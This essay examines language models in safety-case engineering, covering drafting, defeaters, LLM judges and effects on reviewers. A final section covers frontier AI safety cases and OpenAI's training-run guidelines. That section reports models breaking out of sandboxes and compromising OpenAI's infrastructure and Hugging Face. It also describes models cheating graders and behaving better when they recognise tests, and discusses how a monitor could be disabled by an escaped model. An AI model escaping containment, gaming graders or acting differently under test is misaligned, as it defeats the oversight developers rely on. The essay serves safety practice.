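In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a model write complete security cases for PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitoring system, to show that the system met the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Writing a security case is much the same task as writing a safety case. The model was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, so the company's documents stayed private. For each requirement, the model received a short description of the product, searched the documents several times, and wrote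 a tree of claims, arguments and evidence.

The model produced 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of their 356 pieces of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues acknowledge that this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. They treat the 49 without a source as a sign of gaps in the company's documentation. Some may be, but a source would also be missing if the model had failed to find the right document or had made the evidence up.

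They also used the generated cases to train a smaller model that checks whether one statement supports another. In a small test on records from an independent auditor, it was right on 21 of 24 items (88%). The training was fairly easy, because some examples of missing support paired evidence with an unrelated claim. A reviewer more often has to spot evidence that is on the right subject but too weak, such as a mean average precision of 0.93 offered to support a limit on missed signs.

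The product's owner, who is also one of the paper's authors, reviewed a sample of this checker's predictions and agreed with about 42% of them, apparently five out of 12. A second language model, used as a judge, agreed with 25%. The judge gave another checker's explanations an average of 3.3 out of 5, while the product owner gave them 1.9. An organisation that uses one model to check another could easily end up with two models that are both biased towards plausible wording.

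### Similarity and soundness

Many of the published scores measure how closely a model's text resembles a reference answer. In an early example, *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write 32 safety cases, half for an X-ray machine and half for a learned component that recognises road conditions from the sound of a car's tyres. The two sets averaged 0.87 and 0.89 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. But three people who compared the same cases with the published versions rated them only "moderately correct", near the middle of a five-point scale.

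Ikhwantri and Marijan later calculated the same kind of score for what appear to be the same 32 cases, but they compared individual elements instead of whole documents and got an average of 0.04.

Even a well-chosen similarity score wouldn't measure soundness. "The detector meets its limit on missed signs" and "The detector does not meet its limit on missed signs" are nearly identical as text. A sound argument that uses different reasoning from the reference would score badly. For example, GPT-4 added a goal about compliance with safety standards to one version of the X-ray case. The assessors considered it a valid addition, but it would lower a similarity score. The reference may also be wrong. A model that reproduced the York stop-sign example perfectly would also reproduce its inadequate target of 0.90.

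Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, including 14 on safety cases and defeaters. They judged text-similarity scores insufficient and want models tested on private or newly built cases, which the models can't have seen in training, and the results compared with experts' own analyses.

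### Proposing defeaters

A model that suggests doubts about a safety case can do less direct harm than one that writes the argument, because people can reject a bad suggestion. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 172 such doubts, called defeaters, that GPT-4 had written in 2024 for parts of two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it described the flaw, its location and its importance.

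The reviewers liked most of the defeaters but disagreed about which ones were good. For the explanations of why the cruise-control flaws mattered, one reviewer gave top marks to 55 out of 75 and the other to 50. They gave the same score in 42 cases, or 56%. Given how often each used each score, chance alone would produce agreement in about 57%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore slightly negative:

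κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The highest kappa for any part of the scoring was 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the scoring instead and report an average F1 of 0.84. That figure appears to count a score as correct if it matches either reviewer. The best version overall had an F1 between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time. It also gave almost everything top marks, including 47 of 50 descriptions of flaws in the CERN case, so it would hardly reduce the amount people have to read.

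The 172 defeaters covered only nine fragments of argument, about 19 per fragment. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each defeater would need almost 29 hours to sort them, not counting any driving or repeat tests needed to answer the good ones.

Other work from that period has similar limits. Hunter and Cohen (2024) worked on CoDefeater, another tool that uses language models to find defeaters. Graydon and Lehman describe a test in which a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider. Such a test doesn't count useful doubts that the human authors missed, and finding those is the main reason to use a model. Graydon and Lehman also noticed that a hazard analysis should already have covered some of the published defeaters, such as a power failure. A team that gets many such suggestions should probably go back to its hazard analysis.

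### Reviewing a finished case

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published cases against each of four criteria, such as whether the argument was well formed and whether its premises were convincing enough. They used three styles of instruction and repeated each review five times, which produced 960 reviews. One author then rated how informative, factually reliable and useful each review was.

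Detailed instructions made a large difference. On a scale where 1 is best, the average ratings for informativeness were between 1.1 and 2.1 when the instructions set out the steps of a review, and between 2.7 and 3.7 when they didn't. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best overall. But all four models sometimes referred to parts of the argument that didn't exist, and some overlooked duplicate labels even when told to list them. (A few lines of ordinary code would find duplicate labels every time.)

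The models also gave each case a mark out of five. They agreed on individual cases about as often as chance would produce, even though their average marks were all near the middle of the scale. A manager therefore shouldn't base any decision on such a mark.

Nobody had a full list of the faults in these cases, so the study can't show what share the models found. One review that Yu and colleagues present as highly informative pointed out that a claim about an infusion pump had no supporting evidence. That is a real gap, but a trained generalist would find it in the first step of a review. An organisation could learn more by giving a model the same test it gives its staff, using cases with planted faults.

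### What better models change

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the 2026 drafting study used a small model for privacy. Models have improved greatly since, so errors such as inventing elements or missing duplicate labels are probably much rarer now. The older results are a poor guide to what current models can do and may greatly understate it.

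Even a better model can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down, such as whether the person who wrote the stop-sign case compared the two cameras for lens glare. It might flag that the records don't mention glare, which would still be useful. As drafts improve, their remaining errors become harder to see, so how a draft affects the people who check it matters more.

### The competence shadow

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a machine's draft can weaken an engineer's own analysis even when everything in it is correct. The paper is mainly about hazard analysis, on which every safety case depends, and describes four mechanisms:

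- **Framing.** The draft's categories limit what the engineer thinks of. If a draft for an elder-care robot is organised around mechanical failures and collisions, the reviewer may never consider how someone with dementia would react to the robot.
- **Attention.** Checking what is on the page is a task with a clear end, while searching for what is missing has none, so engineers spend most of their time checking.
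- **Confidence.** An engineer who thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft may doubt herself and drop it.
- **Time.** Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

Siddique gives each mechanism a number. Framing leaves 80% of the possible hazards within the engineer's view, 30% of her effort goes into looking for new ones, she keeps 70% of those she finds, and she has 60% of her former time. Suppose she would find 85% of all hazards if she worked alone, and the draft contains 65%. Multiplying everything together gives the share that she and the draft find between them:

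0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

On these figures she would have done better without the draft.

There is good evidence for effects of this general kind. Psychologists have long found that people rely too much on automated advice. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task outside its abilities. But the numbers in the calculation are illustrative, and Siddique says nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

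The claim that the mechanisms multiply is also an assumption, because the paper builds it into a definition. It could easily overstate the damage. An engineer who spends 30% of her effort on searching may find well over 30% of what a full search would find, since the most obvious hazards tend to be found first. The mechanisms may also overlap, if the hazards she would doubt are the same ones the framing has already hidden.

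Siddique goes on to compare four ways of working.

| Way of working | Hazards found, in Siddique's model | Assumption behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews a machine's draft | 68% | The person loses 40% of her time |
| Three people and a machine work separately, then combine their lists | 88% | Nobody loses time |
| People do the analysis and a machine does the formatting and cross-referencing | 84% | Nobody loses time |
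| A person works first, then a machine looks for gaps | 90% | Nobody loses time |

The comparison is uneven because only the first row includes a cut in time. If the person who works first also loses 40% of her time, the last row falls from 90% to about 67%, no better than reviewing a draft. If nobody loses time, reviewing a draft still finds only 70%. So working first helps a lot in this model, but only if managers leave the engineers enough time.

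The result also depends on what share of hazards the machine finds. Siddique writes that reviewing a draft is no worse than working alone once the machine finds 74% of hazards, but the paper's own formula gives 84%. Above about 91%, reviewing a draft would be better than working first. Nobody can say whether a current model reaches these thresholds, because no one has a complete list of a new system's hazards to compare its output with.

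### A division of labour

This uncertainty is a good reason for people to write their own list before they see the model's, so that the organisation can compare the two and learn what each tends to miss.

Suppose the engineers list 20 hazards, a model that hasn't seen their list produces 18, and 15 appear on both. If the two searches were independent, the total number of hazards would be about

20 × 18 / 15 = 24

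The combined list has 23 hazards, which suggests that about one is still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because hazards that engineers rarely think of are often also rare in the model's training text. The team can then show its list to the model and ask what is missing.

The same order suits most of the work on a safety case.

| Task | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Write and date their own list before seeing any machine output | Produces a separate list, then looks for gaps in theirs |
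| Filling a pattern | Check that the pattern fits, and write the reasons | Copies in versions, dates and raw counts, each with a link to its source |
| Drafting the argument | Choose the top claim and decide how to split it | Turns the outline into text and lists every claim without a source |
| Defeaters | Write down their own doubts first, then sort the machine's | Suggests further doubts |
| First reading in a review | Note their own questions, and recheck a random sample of the claims that the model passed | Sorts claims into those that seem sound and those that raise questions |
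| Closing a defeater, accepting the case | Decide, and sign | No part |

This arrangement is a reasonable inference from the evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It also takes more work than asking a model for a draft and reading it through. A team that can't use it everywhere should keep it for hazard analysis and for claims that someone's life depends on.

The safety case should record whether engineers or a language model wrote the first draft of each item. As Siddique points out, a table of hazards that engineers worked out themselves can look identical to one they merely approved. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose storing every machine-written item with its source, its assumptions, the checks on it and the expert's decision. They haven't tested this, but a reviewer who can open the source beside the claim is much more likely to notice when the source doesn't support it.

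### What happens to trainees

None of these studies followed trainees, so the effect on their skill is unknown. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes between people producing good cases because they struggle and producing them despite the struggle. If the struggle is what makes engineers think, a ready-made draft removes the most useful part of the work. Siddique guesses that drafts would strongly influence engineers at first, and that engineers would then learn to compensate and perhaps later become complacent, but this guess is about people who already have the skill.

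Studying worked safety cases is a sensible way for beginners to start. But they may learn mistakes from a language model's unchecked drafts, so a supervisor should correct a draft before using it as a worked case.

The greater risk comes later, when a trainee would normally take on one stage of a live case. Junior engineers typically write first drafts, but this is also the job a manager will most readily give to a model. The trainee then becomes a reviewer before she has built anything herself. To prevent this, the supervisor can have her write her own version and her reasons before she sees the model's, just as she would before hearing the supervisor's opinion. Her final assessment should include at least one case completed without a model, because an engineer who has only corrected drafts may not notice what a draft leaves out.

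## Testing whether the practice works without its authors, and keeping it current

A trainee who passes her assessment has shown she can work alone on a practice case. A real case also depends on the records, other people and the time their managers allow, so her pass doesn't show that the organisation could produce one after its expert leaves. The organisation can test this while the expert is still there to fix any problems. The three tests below get progressively harder, and it makes sense to fix the faults each one reveals before starting the next.

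### Explaining an old case from its records

In the easiest test, a newcomer who has had the training but didn't work on the case gets a day to answer ten questions from its files, such as why the team chose its confidence threshold, what would reopen that decision, and which results would no longer count if the supplier changed the camera. The expert writes down her own answers beforehand, and the newcomer has to cite a record for each answer he gives.

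In the stop-sign case, the newcomer could be asked what the author checked before she called the two cameras comparable. If the answer isn't in the files, he should say so, and the organisation can fill the gap by asking her. A confident guess that she must have checked lens glare would be worse, because a real successor would build on it. If the answer is in the files and he still gets it wrong, either the files are unclear or he needs more training.

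The newcomer should also have to find the files. *Weathering the Unexpected*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes Google's annual disaster drills, in which staff deliberately break systems to see whether the company can cope. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people did, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. If the expert tidied up a folder for the test, this kind of problem would stay hidden.

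A newcomer can pass this test by reading carefully, without being able to make any of the decisions himself.

### Giving two teams the same task

In a harder test, two teams separately build the same part of a case, such as the hazard analysis and ML safety requirements for one function, using the same method and the same description of the system. Differences that would change the design or the decision to release count as failures. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter definition of reliability, under which the two teams should get identical results, but that is too much to expect.

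Such differences can be large. In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same NHS trust analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Both used failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method for listing the ways a process can go wrong, and they divided the process into similar steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The formula used earlier to compare hazard lists from engineers and a language model gives a rough total:

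50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

The combined list had 83 failures, so about 64 would still be missing.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two analyses with the trust's incident reports. Both teams had overlooked omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of failure, accounting for seven of the 22 relevant incidents. Staff had reported those incidents between January 2006 and January 2009, so the teams could have looked them up.

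Comparing the two lists would never have revealed this gap. Teams can fail the test by disagreeing, but they can also agree because they have overlooked the same thing. Someone therefore has to check both results against another source, such as incident reports or the hazard log of a similar product.

When teams disagree, the cause is often a step that left them too much choice. Under ISO 26262, car engineers rate each hazard for how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. For the most severe and frequent hazards, changing the avoidability rating by one class can raise the required level of rigour from C to D, the strictest. Manufacturers also have a motive to choose the lower level, because it makes development cheaper.

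Khastgir and colleagues wrote explicit rules for two of the three ratings, tested them with international experts in a workshop and revised them. They report less variation, but warn that it returns wherever a rule is open to interpretation. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests that fixed steps for modelling the system and a minimum checklist may also help, though it didn't test this with several analysts.

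Khastgir and colleagues consider it impractical for car makers to have two teams do the whole analysis, because of the time and staff required. An organisation without those resources could still have two teams analyse one function.

### When two assessors agree on 75% of claims

The same kind of test works for reviewers. Suppose two assessors separately judge 40 claims from one safety case.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
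|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 22 | 6 |
| A rejects | 4 | 8 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 claims, or 75%, but some of that is luck. A accepts 70% of the claims and B accepts 65%. If they had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56

or 56% of them. Cohen's kappa discounts this chance agreement:

κ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.43

With only 40 claims, this figure is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.74), so a small rise next year would mean little. The table is more informative. Of the 18 claims that at least one assessor rejected, both rejected only eight, so whether a doubtful claim is accepted depends heavily on who reviews it.

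The assessors should then explain their decisions on the ten claims they disagreed on. Suppose A accepted six of them because the report described a check, while B rejected them because there was no record that anyone had carried it out. The guidance probably requires "adequate" evidence without specifying whether a description counts. It should list the record that each type of claim needs and tell assessors to reject any claim without it.

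The other four might have a different cause. If B accepted a mean average precision of 0.93 as proof that the detector finds enough signs, B needs more training, and rewriting the guidance may not help.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors rated the security controls of two AI projects from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases (kappa 0.41). They disagreed mostly where a document described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but no file showed that the project enforced it. Huang and colleagues gave the lower score in ambiguous cases and suggested tying such controls to specific files.

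In 29 of the 30 pairs of scores, the two scores were within one level of each other. Two versions of kappa that give credit for near misses came to 0.58 and 0.73, so an organisation that uses a scale should choose which version to use before it sees the results.

After the guidance is revised, the assessors need a fresh set of claims, because they will remember the old ones. The set should include plenty of bad claims, some with planted faults, because two assessors who learned from the same expert may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

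### Finishing a case while the expert is barred from helping

In the hardest test, a team completes a case and takes it to a decision without the expert. For example, the team might update the stop-sign case for a new camera. The expert can see the work but can't answer questions, and she keeps a dated log of what she would have said. An assessor from outside the team then reviews the result. Google's drills similarly bar critical staff, specialists and leaders from taking part.

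The team has clearly failed if it stops work until the expert comes back. It has also failed if somebody quietly phones her, or if it finishes on time but the assessor finds a serious fault that she had recorded in the first week.

Improvisation can also hide a failure. In one of Google's drills, a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators while the usual approvers were out of reach. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure cost on his own credit card. The data centre would have got its fuel even though the procedure had failed. Similarly, a safety team that gets through by copying last year's justifications hides a failure in its own practice.

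The test should take place under a normal workload, because a team that drops all its other work for the test might pass it but never finish another case once that work resumes. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics for risk analysis but completed only eight. Seven of the others were not completed because the participants had no time, and three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary.

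Nobody should release a product based on the test until the expert has reviewed the case. Google likewise requires a plan for reversing each drill. It also exempts services whose teams already know they would fail, since a drill would only cause an outage. If an organisation knows that only the expert can write a verification plan, it should train someone else to write one before running the test.

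In the nearest published example, the SMIRK team applied AMLAS largely without its authors' help, but this doesn't show whether another organisation's records and staff are good enough.

### How many qualified people are enough

Once people have passed these tests, the organisation can calculate its chance of losing everyone who is qualified. If each qualified person has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, as assumed earlier, and departures are independent, the chance of losing all of them in that year is 15% with one person, 2.25% (0.15²) with two and about 0.34% (0.15³) with three. Even if the organisation fills every vacancy at the end of each year, its chance of losing everyone at least once in ten years is about 80% with one person, 20% with two and 3% with three.

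Departures often aren't independent. A shared project may close, or a competitor may hire the whole team. When one person leaves, the others take on her work and may soon want to leave too. Suppose each person's overall chance of leaving in a given year is still 15%, but this now includes a 5% chance of an event that makes everyone leave.

| Qualified people | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, with a shared 5% risk |
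|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 5.1% |

A third person in the same team adds little protection because they face the same risk as the other two. Someone at another site, on another project or at a partner company would add much more.

When Google simulated an earthquake that cut off its headquarters, the system that tracked approvals kept working, but all the critical approvers were at headquarters, and only they could change who approved what. An organisation should therefore give somebody outside the safety team the authority to appoint a new assessor.

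### Carrying assurance over to a retrained model

A safety case can go out of date even if everyone who wrote it stays. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. Under current practice, a retrained model therefore needs a full new assessment. They propose a three-stage process that would make the reassessment proportionate to the change.

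While building the original case, engineers first ask what change would invalidate each of its assumptions, context, justifications and evidence. They then set up monitors for those changes and record why each monitor exists. For example, a speech recogniser trained only on adult voices needs a monitor that detects other voices. A moisture sensor could warn that a sign detector has entered fog too thick for it. Satellite positioning can catch some of the sign detector's false reports, because a car on a British motorway is unlikely to meet a 30 mph sign.

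The second stage starts when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. Someone who understands the safety case works out which parts of it the change affects and writes a change impact report. The team may retrain the model, but it could also restrict where the system operates and narrow the claim.

If the team retrains, it ideally changes only part of the model and repeats only the AMLAS activities that the change affects. It then updates the monitors to match the new safety case.

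This last stage is the least developed. In transfer learning, developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the fixed layers and the old data may not need new assurance. This is reasonable for the records of how people gathered and labelled the old images, which haven't changed, but reusing old test results is risky. The model's output depends on all the layers together, so retraining a few can change its answer for any image. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn in increments.

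Until somebody develops one, a cautious team can reuse the hazard analysis, the requirements and the old data records if the change doesn't affect them, but should repeat every verification test. It should also compare the old and new detectors' results on each of the same 473 approaches, because equal totals don't rule out a new failure. If each detector was late on one approach, but not the same one, retraining has introduced a failure that someone needs to explain. Developers also learn more about the verification data with each repeat, so the team will need new footage from time to time.

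Monitors can also mislead. In one of the proposal's examples, a safety case assumes that the system encounters a class of object once every ten hours, and a monitor counts how often the model reports one. If the model begins to miss these objects, the count will fall even if the system is encountering more of them. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm for unusually low counts as well as high ones.

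### Changes that should reopen a claim

Some changes will never trigger an automatic monitor, so the team also needs a written list.

| Change | What to re-examine |
|---|---|
| Someone retrains the model or changes its confidence threshold | Every test result, and the monitors |
| A supplier changes the camera, scanner, computer or software library | Whether the test data still resemble the real inputs, and the integration tests |
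| Inputs shift, for example because of a new design of sign or a different mix of patients | The data requirements and the estimated failure rate |
| People use the system outside its stated conditions | The scope of the top claim, and the controls that should prevent such use |
| Someone removes a safeguard elsewhere, such as the map of known signs | The limits set for the component |
| Users begin to accept or ignore the output without thinking | Every claim that relies on a human check |
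| Emergency stops or driver takeovers become more frequent | The component's recent errors, and the assumptions behind its limits |
| An incident reveals a hazard that isn't in the log | The hazard analysis, and the requirements based on it |

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, has appendices on two of these changes. One covers children misdiagnosed by AI used outside its intended purpose, and the other updates to AI software or scanners.

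Each row also needs a named person who would hear about the change. News of a different camera may reach only the purchasing department, which won't pass it on unless someone has explained that a safety case depends on the camera.

### What hospitals learned about a prostate-cancer tool

Three NHS trusts have tried out the Paige Prostate Suite, software that looks for cancer in images of biopsy slides and grades any it finds. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) is based on one of these trusts. Paterson and colleagues describe the safety case as an application of AMLAS, but the published case uses its own method, which starts from the hospital's workflow.

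The software already had regulatory approval in the UK. A team of clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers asked what would happen if each flow of information in the hospital were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. They found eight hazards and compared them with the log from the software's development.

Four of the eight hazards were more specific versions of a single entry in that log, on errors in measuring or grading a cancer. Three concern the tissue map, an overlay that highlights suspicious tissue, which can mark too little, too much or the wrong part. The fourth is a cancer grade that differs from the pathologist's. The designers had recorded the general problem, but not in enough detail for a hospital to train its pathologists to look out for each kind of error.

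The tissue map introduced three hazards, but it also guards against another. The software marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer, and in an earlier study without the map, this misled a pathologist. The software had correctly flagged a slide as cancerous but marked a benign spot, and the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. The map makes this less likely by showing every suspicious area. On one slide in the NHS study, the software marked benign tissue, but the map highlighted the real cancer, which measured 0.6 mm, along with some healthy tissue.

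The hospital's own rules created another risk. To keep patients' identities from the software, the hospital's systems removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards, so a mistake could attach a result to the wrong patient. The hospital's IT specialists reduced this risk by creating a unique link for each patient. The three trusts connected the software in three different ways, so the manufacturer could hardly have analysed every arrangement in advance.

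The case has weaknesses. Jia and colleagues rate the severity of pointing to the wrong spot as negligible, based on experience in the hospital so far, even though the earlier study contained a reversed diagnosis. With the highest severity rating, the overall risk would rise from minor to moderate. They say the rating would have to change if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the tissue, but someone has to measure whether they have. The lowest-level claims in the published argument still need evidence from local safety teams. The team also relied on judgement for the risk ratings because it couldn't calculate how often each error occurs.

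The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) announced the publication of the wider evaluation in July. Clare Verrill, who led the evaluation and is an author of the safety case, said it provides vital evidence that the NHS can safely use such tools alongside expert pathologists. The safety case's claims would still need to be re-examined for a new scanner or software version.

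### Who changes the method, the patterns and the training

Jia and colleagues recommend using such findings to update the hazard log, the software, the safeguards and the clinicians' training. An organisation with several safety cases also has to ask whether a gap came from a method or pattern that the other cases share. The prostate findings could lead to changes like these:

| What to change | Example | Owner |
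|---|---|---|
| The case | Add the hazard that the software finds a cancer but marks too little of it. | Whoever is responsible for the system in use |
| The method | Repeat the hazard analysis at every site, with that site's IT manager. | Method owner |
| The patterns | Add a standard doubt: could this result reach the wrong patient's record? | Pattern owner |
| The training | Add a practice case in which closely spaced samples lead the software to mark too much tissue and miscalculate the tumour's length. | Training lead |

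Each method owner needs a deputy. After an incident, the owner should decide by a fixed date whether the method must change, and write down the reasons even if it doesn't. Someone else should approve the decision, because the person who wrote a method may be slow to see its faults. In the hospital trust with the two antibiotic teams, a method owner who read the incident reports could have added a step requiring every team to consult those reports.

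Owners also need to track versions. Huang and colleagues package their assessment rules as a numbered policy, so anyone can tell which rules produced a result. Each safety case should likewise list the versions of the method and patterns it used. If someone discovers that a pattern wrongly allowed mean average precision as evidence for a limit on missed signs, the pattern's owner can then find every system in use whose safety case relied on it.

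Adding a requirement after every incident can make a method too strict to be useful. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of their rules on five projects. Under the strictest, in which one weak control cancels out the strong ones grouped with it, every project got the worst possible score both before and after security improvements. A method owner should therefore try each revision on a few old cases, some sound and some faulty, and check that assessors can still tell them apart.

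## Safety cases for frontier AI models, where the method is still unsettled

A stop-sign detector does one task, so a list of the changes that reopen a claim about it is manageable. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, may write software for one user and summarise a contract for the next. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write safety cases for such models too, but nobody can list a frontier model's operating conditions the way they can list the roads, weather and light for a detector. AMLAS mainly addresses traditional supervised learning, and developers have not yet settled on an equivalent for frontier models.

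### What changes with a general-purpose model

Under AMLAS, engineers derive hazards from the system's purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to start from the harms, such as a serious cyberattack, and ask whether any user, or the model acting alone, could cause them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, use by the company's own staff, and use by the public as separate settings. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). A model that is acceptably safe in a sandbox may be unsafe once it can edit the company's source code, so each setting needs its own safety argument.

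A stop-sign detector can only draw boxes, but the developers of a general-purpose model have to test it after training to find out what it can do, and their list of its capabilities is never complete. A better prompt or a new tool may enable the model to do something it failed at in every test, even months after the company accepted the safety case.

Testing can also miss rare failures. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who points out that a problem can be too rare to show up in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it. If users gave the model ten million tasks a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day. Supporting a limit of one failure in a million tasks by testing alone would take about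 three million representative tasks without a failure. Even that would be weak evidence if the model could tell tests from real use and behaved better in tests.

A frontier model is also updated more often than a detector, and its updates are harder to contain. It changes throughout training and can do damage before training ends, so a safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet.

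### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI learned in 2026 that training and testing can be dangerous in themselves. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

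*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The top claim would be that continuing the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It is working on a framework to codify the practice.

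According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, the documentation should cover three technical layers:

- **Alignment training.** People and AI agents check the training tasks and graders for faults, because a model can learn to earn high scores by cheating. The developers also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- **Containment.** The developers harden the sandbox and the infrastructure it runs on, and keep attacking both to find weaknesses. They store records of what the agents did in a form nobody can alter.
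- **Monitoring.** Monitors should catch nearly all known types of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

These layers may fail together, as a detector's errors in successive frames often do. Suppose the sandbox fails to stop 1% of escape attempts and the monitor misses 1%. If these failures were independent, both layers would fail in one attempt out of 10,000. But if half of the monitor's misses happened because the model had already escaped and taken over the monitor's machine, both would fail in 0.5% of attempts, or 50 times as often. This is a practical concern, since the models in the Hugging Face incident reached OpenAI's own infrastructure.

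The operational guidelines resemble the review procedure for conventional components. Someone other than the author looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

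Three vetoes are a strong safeguard only if the people who hold them read the safety case carefully. The organisations that approved the Nimrod safety case did not. The leaders in charge of a training run are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that this responsibility should count in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also lead them to hide an incident unless the review rewards prompt reporting.

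After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by experiment. They might remove one ingredient from the training to see whether the misbehaviour disappears, or rerun the model many times from the same point to see how often it recurs. Staff can ask for the original records. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings when the investigation ends. The developers should also be able to trace everything they used a misaligned model for, such as generating training data or grading another model, because the fault could otherwise survive in its successors after the company deletes the original.

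### What another laboratory could copy

The guidelines contain several rules that another laboratory could adopt within weeks. They leave most of the technical judgement to whoever applies them.

| Part | Ready to copy | Still to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check tasks and graders for faults before training on them | How many undetected faults are tolerable |
| Containment | Keep unalterable records, and attack the sandbox continually | Which attacks it must withstand, given what the model may learn to do |
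| Monitoring | Pause the run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert | The alert threshold, the deadline and the number of staff on duty |
| Review | Require a dissent report, a reply and individual vetoes | Who is competent to write the report, and how much risk justifies a veto |
| Incidents | Trace the model's outputs, warn outsiders, publish the findings | How to tell a root cause from something that merely occurred alongside it |

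The monitoring row shows how much the right-hand column matters. If a monitor reads a million records a day and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, people have 1,000 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A smaller laboratory that copied the rule without the staff would either pause its training constantly or make the monitor less sensitive. If it made the monitor less sensitive, it could still truthfully state in its safety case that urgent alerts pause the run.

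OpenAI has also lost two people, David Robinson and Jasmine Wang, who knew a great deal about the method it was still codifying. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported in early October that Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, had resigned. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In the same month, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that OpenAI had just fired all three of them. The letter gives one side of the dismissals.

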